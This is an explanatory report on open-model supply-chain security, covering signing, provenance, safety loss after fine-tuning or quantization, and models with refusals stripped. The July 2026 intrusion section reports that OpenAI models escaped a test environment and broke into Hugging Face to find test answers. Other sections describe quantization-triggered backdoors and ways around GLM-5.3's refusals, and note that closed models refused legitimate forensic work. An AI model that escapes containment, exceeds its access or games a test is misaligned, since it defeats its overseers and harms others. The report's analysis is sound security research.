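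Pinning a model to one version requires a commit hash after `revision`, because a label such as `main` always points to the newest version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats reliance on such labels as a programming fault, because a system's behavior can change even if nobody has edited its code. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found an average of 12 changes per model among those whose owners replaced the weights without a new version label.

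Pinning keeps a model at the chosen version even if that version is bad. For example, someone who pinned one of Mir2k's GGUF models before its template changed would still have had the trojan. Users also won't receive security fixes unless they change the pin.

Pinning also has technical gaps. The tokenizer has its own loading call, which needs its own pin. If the configuration points to Python code in another repository, the user has to pin that code separately. The user also has to trust the hub to return the right files for the hash. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying a checked model to the organization's own storage and loading it from there.

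### How model signing works

A commit hash identifies a version but doesn't prove who made it. Model signing adds that proof. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025), the Open Source Security Foundation, announced a standard for it called OpenSSF Model Signing. Contributors included Google, Nvidia, HiddenLayer, IBM and Microsoft. The accompanying software can use Sigstore, a service for signing software without a permanent secret key. Signing with Sigstore works like this:

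1. The software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a list, called a manifest, with each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that account and expires soon afterwards.
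4. The software signs the manifest with the key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. A company can search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

To check the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the one the user expects. For example, IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to check for the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com`. An attacker can easily make a valid signature with another email address, so the check is useless if the user accepts any signer. The checksum in ONNX's old download function had a similar weakness.

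A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, so an attacker can edit those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it before use would have blocked the attack in that study.

### Who signs, and who checks

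NVIDIA signs every model version in NGC, its own model catalog. According to HiddenLayer, Kaggle is adopting the standard as well.

Hugging Face has long supported an older method, in which owners sign individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on its website to check whether a signature was valid. Both studies predate the 2025 standard, so signing may be more common now.

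Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies' servers still don't normally check signatures automatically when they download a model. Red Hat sells a tool that does this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, but administrators have to label the programs they want it to check.

### Checking a quantized copy

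The developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized copies that volunteers make. Volunteers can sign these copies themselves, but a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored one. To confirm that a copy comes from the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and check whether the result is identical.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available, but details of the software build were missing.

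Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. They matched only one file using the information on the model cards. The cards left out two details that explained most of the failures. One was the exact recipe, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" does not show which tensors the volunteer stored at higher precision. The other was a setting that controls how often the processor rounds.

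When a computer rounds can change its result. Suppose it keeps only two digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12. If it rounds after each operation, it gets 1.4 and then 1.5. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.6. During quantization, such differences can change the stored weights. With the recipe and the right rounding, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. In a test on one model, fixing the rounding setting had no measurable effect on quality.

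Volunteers could therefore make their files checkable with little effort. But a match shows only that the volunteer did not tamper with the model while quantizing it. If the full-precision weights contain a backdoor that quantization activates, repeating the quantization will reproduce the backdoor.

### Would signatures have stopped the known attacks?

Supporters promote signing as a defense against tampering, but the attackers in the main known campaigns published their own repositories and could have signed them with their own accounts. The table compares two rules a user might follow.

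| Case | Accept any valid signature | Accept only the original developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | Not stopped | Stopped, if the user checked before running the script |
| Fake Qwen2 models with miners | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Poisoned GGUF files from Mir2k and timdedid | Not stopped | Stopped, but so are honest volunteers' files |
| Fake Llama model built by an AI agent | Not stopped | Stopped |
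| Reused account names (demonstration only) | Not stopped | Stopped |

The stricter rule works in every case because it blocks every model from a stranger, but it also blocks the genuine model if its developer hasn't signed it. A bank that uses five models from three companies could accept this, but someone looking for a quantized or "uncensored" model could not, because the original developer usually doesn't publish one.

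Signing would help more if an attacker broke into a developer's Hugging Face account and replaced a model. The attacker could upload new files, but couldn't sign them as the developer without also taking over the developer's signing identity.

### What model cards leave out

Many uploaders leave parts of a model card's metadata blank. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. More than half of the entries for the license and for the method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, were empty.

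The text of a model's card sometimes identifies its parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases with known parents. A simple program that picked out model names from the card found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. The first name it found was correct in 54.2%, compared with 44.2% for the top guess of a method that predicted parents from known family relationships. But this works only if the uploader was honest, since nothing prevents someone from falsely naming a famous model as the parent.

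Ajibode and colleagues built software to infer missing information about models from a repository's tags and from which settings appear in `config.json`, because different kinds of reuse tend to add or remove particular settings. It identified the type of network correctly 97.7% of the time and the model's task 91.3% of the time. Adding the predicted reuse methods raised the number of family lines they could trace step by step from 31,795 to 131,788. These labels are still guesses, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's history can edit both the tags and the configuration.

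### Licenses that change down the chain

Ancestry also matters legally, because a model's license may restrict what people can do with its derivatives. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had licenses that forbid certain uses, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licenses.

License restrictions often disappear as models are reused. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses tend to change from restrictive company terms, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to more permissive ones. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from model to software project dropped restrictive terms. In Ajibode and colleagues' data, about a third of the license sequences contained a conflict, most often a change from non-commercial to commercial terms.

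Some of these changes may be legal, for example, if the original developer gave separate permission. But a company that reads only the license on the last model in the chain could build a product that an earlier license forbids. Predicting a missing license from a model's settings can flag a possible conflict, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

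Researchers can also look for signs of where a model came from in its outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative still answers much like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives both models many random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. The test also compares the suspected derivative with unrelated models, because any two language models will sometimes agree by chance. For example, if a model matches its suspected parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and no unrelated model on more than 450, the model and its suspected parent are probably related.

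Similar outputs do not show which model came first, and two models derived from the same parent may also resemble each other. Searching for an unknown parent is harder than checking one suspected parent, because every extra candidate adds another chance of a false match.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to identify its derivatives. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, and a derivative can keep traces of this pattern. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model should match this pattern only by chance. With ten blocks of text, the chance of matching the order perfectly is 1 in 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1). The paper's test checks for a weaker pattern across far more text.

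This method suits developers who want to show that someone reused their model. It can work even when they see only text that the suspected derivative generated. Most people who download models can't use the method because they don't know the order of the training data.

### Inventories of a model's components

Software companies often keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the company can search its lists for affected products. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats for these lists, and both now have fields for details about AI models, such as their training datasets and intended uses.

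Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The inventories scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness.

| Information | Share of inventories that included it |
|---|---|
| License | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
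| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Even the average score is inflated, because every inventory got full marks for required fields, which mostly identify the inventory itself, for example by its format and serial number. The zero for intended use, however, probably reflects a weakness in the tool, since many model cards include that information.

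An inventory made this way repeats whatever the uploader wrote, including any mistakes or lies. Sharif, who has proposed an internet standard for tracking models, points out that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX provides cryptographic proof of a model's history. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed inventory during training and records hashes of the files involved. This is better evidence than a list compiled afterwards, but the developer has to run the tool during training, so it can't recover the history of models already on the hub.

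## How much depends on the hub itself?

Anyone who loads a model from Hugging Face by name depends on the company to deliver the right files. Someone who could write to its storage could change models that millions of people download. In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's internal systems and gained write access to some of its source code. The company found no sign that they had changed any public models, but it relied largely on its own records to reach that finding. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the deal still needs regulatory clearance.

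### What someone inside the hub could change

While a stolen publisher login lets an attacker change only the models that the publisher controls, an attacker with write access to the hub's storage could change any model, including those from companies with excellent security. Users would probably not notice, because they would still load the model by the same name from the same website.

An attacker who controlled the hub could add malicious code to a model or plant a backdoor in its weights. Pinning a version gives less protection in this case, because the hub both looks up the version and delivers the files. Checking the original developer's signature would reveal the change, but few publishers sign their models.

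Hugging Face also publishes the software that downloads and loads models. A malicious change to that software could harm users even if every model they download is genuine.

In the week of May 27, 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets used by Spaces, the hub's hosted applications, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*. Spaces often need these secrets, such as passwords and keys, to use other services. The company revoked the exposed access tokens and emailed the affected users. It also advised everyone to switch to fine-grained tokens, which limit what a thief can do. A stolen token with broad write permission could let the thief replace its owner's models.

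### A few models get most of the downloads

An attacker would need to change only a few models to reach most users. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) examined a month of downloads for 45,588 text classification models on Hugging Face. The 20 most popular had about 73 million downloads, or 86.1% of the total. The top 46, about 0.1% of the models, had 94.85%. Around 61% of the models had no downloads that month.

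Those figures are more than two years old, cover only one kind of model, and include many downloads of old models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate share of downloads, so it also counted downloads of models less than a year old separately, which better shows what developers are adopting now. The old models still matter for security, because an attacker could change them as easily as new ones.

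Popular models come from a wider range of publishers than the download figures might suggest. According to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Meta had made eight of the 100 models that Spaces used most, Google seven, Stability AI five, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Fudan University four each. Someone who took over Meta's account could therefore have changed eight of these models, compared with all 100 for someone with write access to the hub's storage.

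### The July 2026 intrusion

The intruders were OpenAI models that had left a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. They were active from July 9 to July 13, 2026, and spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of these servers run intruders' code. The intruders then collected internal credentials and used them to enter several clusters (groups of servers that work together). The dataset worked much like a malicious model, because its settings caused the software that read them to run code. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws that allowed this.

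Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the intrusion, 7,677 of them on July 11. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. But software can try thousands of approaches in a weekend, and a few successes were enough. Hugging Face's monitoring system detected signs of the intrusion but did not mark them as urgent or alert the staff on call. The company says a serious warning now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

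### Did the intruders change any models?

Hugging Face's first disclosure, on July 16, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. A much more detailed report followed on July 27. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes it, and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) gives more detail about the logs. The main findings on tampering were these:

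| What Hugging Face checked | What it found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal source code | The intruders had write access to a few repositories but made no unauthorized changes | A review of the code's history and the instructions for building it |
| Published packages and container images | No changes | Checksums matched the expected values |
| An internal database about datasets | The intruders read it but did not change it | The database's audit log |
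| Login tokens made with a stolen key | The intruders used them only to read their own datasets | Records of how the intruders used the tokens |

The intruders also reached five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face said this was the only customer content they had accessed.

The intruders' write access to source code could have been the most serious problem for people who download models, since a malicious change might have ended up in software they install. The intruders used it to propose a change, apparently to see how Hugging Face's automated build system would respond. trackr.live reports that a rule about what the build system may run prevented malicious edits to its scripts, and no change reached users.

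The intruders' behavior also limited the damage. They wanted test answers and had no apparent reason to alter models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that whenever the intruders sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result. The limited damage therefore does not show that Hugging Face could have stopped someone with the same access who wanted to plant a backdoor.

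The checksums are the strongest evidence in the table, if Hugging Face kept the expected values where the intruders could not edit them. The logs are weaker evidence because they show only what the system recorded and what investigators recognized. For example, a simple search of the logs found just a quarter of the stolen secrets because the intruders had encoded their data. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Dubach also warns, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that the absence of bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that no data left the company.

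When Hugging Face published its July 27 report, no outside investigator had confirmed it. By August 26 there were four accounts, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, and an unpaid joint investigation by the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to breached.company (2026), the four agree on the forensic evidence. Their agreement makes the account of what the intruders did more credible, but it is weaker support for the claim that every public model is unchanged, because Hugging Face holds the storage and most of its records.

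Anyone who downloaded a model before July 9 can compare its checksum with that of the same version on the hub today. If they match, the hub's file is the same as it was before the intrusion. Many people have old copies of the most popular models, so someone would probably have noticed if one of those had been secretly changed. A change to a rarely downloaded model could go unnoticed for much longer.

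### Cleaning up, and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The intruders had left code from hacking exercises across the servers. Staff had trouble telling this code from a real rootkit (software that hides an attacker's presence), so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that studied the incident, lists replacing credentials on a large scale among the measures that worked.

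Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models through a commercial service, but they refused much of the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. noze reports that the company used a version that Nvidia had quantized. The work took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face says it would normally take. The stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

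Hugging Face recommends that other organizations choose and test a model for this purpose before they need one. That is sensible advice for anyone who gets models from the hub, since it would be unwise to download a new one during an intrusion there.

### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, announced on September 3, 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of $150 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go toward keeping employees.

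Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model developer. Users would still choose their own models, software and cloud services, and would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. Huang also said that Nvidia could improve the hub's reliability, safety and model evaluation. Nvidia's money and engineers could improve these substantially. Nvidia already signs the models in its own catalog, but in his announcement Huang did not promise to do the same for models on Hugging Face.

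The main objection to the acquisition is that Nvidia would own a service its competitors rely on. Hugging Face works with AMD, which makes rival chips, and with Amazon and Google, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

Nvidia could also influence which models people find. It is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, so it would run the search results and trending list where its own models compete. A small ranking advantage for Nvidia's models, or for models that run best on its chips, would be hard for outsiders to detect. Huang has made promises about what users can choose, but not about how the hub ranks those choices.

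Rankings also affect security, because many people try whatever is at the top. After the fake OpenAI release reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May, the company promised to review how the list works, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026).

The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department declined to comment. It has been investigating Nvidia's wider business conduct for years.

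As of December 4, 2026, Nvidia's Hugging Face deal needed regulatory clearance, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November had not derailed the plan.

### One hub or many copies?

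Having most models in one place makes it easier to find and remove malicious ones. In November 2026, one researcher could search all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face for poisoned templates. When Hugging Face disables a repository, new downloads from it stop everywhere. If the same models were spread across 50 independent sites, researchers would have to search all 50 and report to each one, and some sites might not respond. Smaller hubs may also lack a scanner designed for models, as ModelScope did in Pradhan and colleagues' test.

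However, removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies elsewhere. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that people also get open models from sites like ModelScope, that cloud services may store their own copies, and that companies often download a model once and then use it internally. One of the poisoned GGUF models was still available from Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original. Hugging Face's content rules also apply only to what it hosts.

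Copies, often called mirrors, protect users if something goes wrong at the hub. How much they help depends on whether they update automatically:

| What happens at the hub | A mirror that updates automatically | A fixed copy |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a model | Copies the altered files at the next update | Keeps the original |
| The hub removes a malicious model | May remove it too | Keeps the malicious model |
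| The developer fixes a fault | Gets the fix | Keeps the fault |
| The hub goes offline | Still works | Still works |

A hospital that relies on three models would probably do best with fixed copies it has tested, as long as someone regularly checks the hub for fixes and removals. A person who tries several new models a week benefits more from using the hub directly, because removals matter more to them than protection from a rare break-in.

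People can also compare the checksums of fixed copies with those on the hub, as they could after the July intrusion. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to alter every copy, which is much harder if different organizations hold them.

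## What happens when downloaded models are deployed without testing?

A downloaded model can be unsafe to deploy even if nobody who worked on it meant harm. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and test whether they do. But fine-tuning, merging or quantizing a model can weaken its refusals, so the original test results may not apply to a derivative. Some uploaders also remove refusals on purpose, and in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as modified this way. Public evidence that criminals have used those models is mostly indirect.

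### Why safety tests do not carry over

A model learns to refuse harmful requests, and this behavior depends on the same weights as everything else the model does. Fine-tuning changes those weights to improve performance on a new task. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, the training does not reward the model for refusing them. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a chat model to answer patients' questions about appointments. The training rewards a change to the weights that makes those answers slightly better, even if the change also makes the model more willing to explain how to forge a prescription.

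Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning on math problems, movie-review sentiment or code. The models complied with more harmful requests, and even more if the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

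Fine-tuning a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safety, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites Qi and colleagues and several later studies. Screening the examples for toxic text does not help, because they contain none. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that deliberate fine-tuning attacks could weaken even models with strong safety training, so choosing such a model does not fully solve the problem.

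### When quantization weakens refusals

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning and quantization on one version of Llama 3.1, which the researchers had given a backdoor meant to appear after a merge. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded with and without the backdoor's trigger.

| Version of the altered model | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
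|---|---|---|
| Before any further change | 0% | 0% |
| After light fine-tuning | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| After 8-bit quantization | 72.5% | 91.67% |

The fine-tuning had little effect, probably because it was a single round on 1,000 examples with very small adjustments to the weights. Quantization activated the backdoor and weakened the model's original safety training. It would probably weaken an untampered model's safety training much less. According to the paper, merging shifts the weights further than either fine-tuning or quantization.

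Researchers are working on repairs. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes restoring refusals during quantization, so developers do not have to repeat the fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch for models that someone else has already fine-tuned. But users will apply a repair only if they know something is wrong, and that information may be missing from the model card.

The researchers who developed the patch collected about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face and narrowed these to about 1,300. They then had a language model check whether each model card documented the task, the training method, the data and safety. They describe organizations having to decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without a full account of how it was made.

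### How flagged models spread into other software

A warning on a model's page also does little for people who get the model as part of something else. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar traced where flagged models end up. They started with 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as having security problems in January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and Spaces that used the models.

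| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | What used or included them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models built on flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These models contain potentially unsafe files, a separate problem from weak refusals. Many are probably harmless, as with those in Protect AI's other counts. The model mentioned most often on GitHub was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests.

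Excluding test models, the most widely used flagged model was a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and only four of its 24 derivatives had switched to safetensors. Five projects included the classifier in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one of these images may never see the warning on the model's page.

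Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were themselves flagged. The number with inherited problems may be higher, because most of the sentiment classifier's derivatives had no scan results.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers load these models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code. None of the recurring patterns they found checked a file's hash or publisher before loading it. When the code did contain a condition, it served a practical purpose, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the disk.

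In 554 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the model's flaw, and the researchers judged 553 of them unsafe. That figure probably overstates the danger on up-to-date software, because it includes code that omits the settings for restricted loading or safetensors. PyTorch now restricts loading by default, and Transformers prefers safetensors. The 48 places where developers explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code` are more worrying, because newer versions of the library still apply that setting.

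If a Python or JavaScript package has a known flaw, tools such as Dependabot can alert every project that uses it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI models have no mature equivalent.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Some makers of derivative models remove the refusals deliberately. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models on the hub in July, about 0.2% of the total, had the tags "abliterated," "uncensored" or "heretic." Uploaders choose the tags, so the count omits untagged models whose refusals were removed and may include some models that still refuse many requests.

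A model modified to remove its refusals answers most of the requests that the original would turn down, from crude jokes to malware. One uploader claims that their version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another claims a refusal rate of zero for a version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. That version was on Hugging Face about a week after the original came out, according to jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*.

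Models stripped of their refusals can cause trouble without a malicious user. A company might choose one for a customer service chatbot because the model fits on its servers, or build on a derivative whose card does not mention that an ancestor had lost its refusals. The chatbot might then help customers with nearly anything. People who look for stripped models also have to rely on uploads from strangers, and both of Mir2k's models with the hidden trojan were labeled as stripped.

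### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

How much a stripped model matters depends on what it can do. The developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

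*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56 (14%). On 100 harder tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved none of these tasks.

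Another test measured willingness instead of ability. In a simulated world, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to attack a critical system, which it refused to do when asked directly. They then tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each:

- Two methods that left the weights unchanged worked 64% and 92% of the time.
- After the researchers removed the refusals from the weights, the model complied all 50 times.

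The score of 50 out of 50 comes from one simulated scenario and is statistically consistent with a refusal rate of up to about 6%. The stripped model still refused 2% to 12% of a wider set of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before the modification. Its performance on science questions did not fall, so a company that tested only its general knowledge would not notice the difference.

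Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But two of the three methods are impossible through Anthropic's service, because users cannot reach the weights or write the start of the model's reasoning. The comparison therefore reflects differences in access as much as differences in safety training. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, said in July, when discussing GLM-5.2, that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. More time for safety work might have made GLM-5.3's refusals harder to bypass with prompts, but would not have stopped people from removing them.

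Vonk notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it keeps its weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But others have confirmed that the model is capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks and cyberdefense, though about four months behind the best US models. The research group Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox.

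Earlier, more reassuring findings soon went out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, US and UK government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, could not fully exploit any of 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. The same month, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

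### Should a hub host stripped models?

Critics object mainly to how widely the models are distributed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys." Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic."

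Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing models' refusals, considers those refusals censorship. In Weidmann's view, removing them just makes a model answer questions, and that doesn't mean anyone will use the answers to do harm. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai makes a related case for open models in general, arguing that defenders need good tools too. Fasano and colleagues also say that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people who protect computer systems.

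In the best-known example of defensive use, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its own investigation in July after closed models refused much of the work. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) uses the case to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. The case is good evidence for open weights but weaker evidence for hosting versions with their safeguards removed, since the reports do not say that Hugging Face used one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could help develop exploits even with its normal safeguards in place.

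Much of the disagreement is over how many people would be unable or unwilling to strip a model of its refusals themselves. Hosting a stripped copy of the full GLM-5.3 may not add many capable attackers, because the model needs data-center hardware. Anyone who can pay for that can probably also afford the few thousand dollars of computing time that Anthropic spent on removing the refusals, though they may lack the skill to do it.

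The argument for restricting downloads is stronger for GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on hardware that jyn estimates costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. In one of Anthropic's sessions, it turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. The same work would have cost $20.40 on Z.ai's service. The supervisor was a security researcher, so a beginner might not have managed it, but a ready-made stripped version spares a beginner one of the difficult steps.

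Hugging Face has not set a clear rule for which of these models it removes. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but it left up the same uploader's other stripped models and other people's models marketed for hacking. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated these models differently. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about such models.

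### What links hosted models to real misuse

The evidence on hacking shows interest and ability more clearly than actual attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. They were discussing how to get past the ordinary model's refusals with prompts, which doesn't require a copy from Hugging Face with the refusals removed.

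*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from early fall that the warnings were exaggerated, because more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights there was little public sign of major harm. A wave of critical security flaws followed in October. By October 30 Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it." The wave does not settle whether the warnings were exaggerated, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and someone is usually already fixing a flaw when it is published. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the attacker gets people to visit the page.

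Even if criminals were using stripped models regularly, outsiders might not know. A company that runs a closed model can check its users' requests for signs of an attack, but someone who downloads a model can run it in private, and the hub's records show only the download.

The link to misuse is more direct for fake sexual images. In June 2026, Transformer, which also published Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The tools targeted a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior US political figures. Defenders of stripped models can argue that researchers might use them as well as criminals, but that argument is much harder to make for a tool aimed at a particular person.

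## Who has to check a shared model, and what should they check?

In practice, whoever runs a shared model has to do most of the checking. EU law requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them, but it places almost no obligations on people who publish modified copies. Hubs mainly have to respond when someone reports a problem. An organization can do the most useful checks itself in a few days, though these checks will not reliably find a backdoor in the weights.

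### Hugging Face's own rules

Hugging Face's content policy puts the first duty on uploaders. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk before publishing a model that others could use to make sexual material involving children or to promote terrorism. Hugging Face can remove the model or suspend the account. The policy also bans content designed to damage or break into computer systems or to generate malicious code.

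The ban on hacking tools depends on what a model is designed for, which may explain why Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version marketed for cyberattacks but kept a more neutrally named one from the same uploader. That doesn't explain why another GLM-5.3 derivative stayed up. According to Stokel-Walker, this model's page called it "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators said it had produced working ransomware in tests. If removal depends on the page's wording, an uploader can avoid it by rewriting the page.

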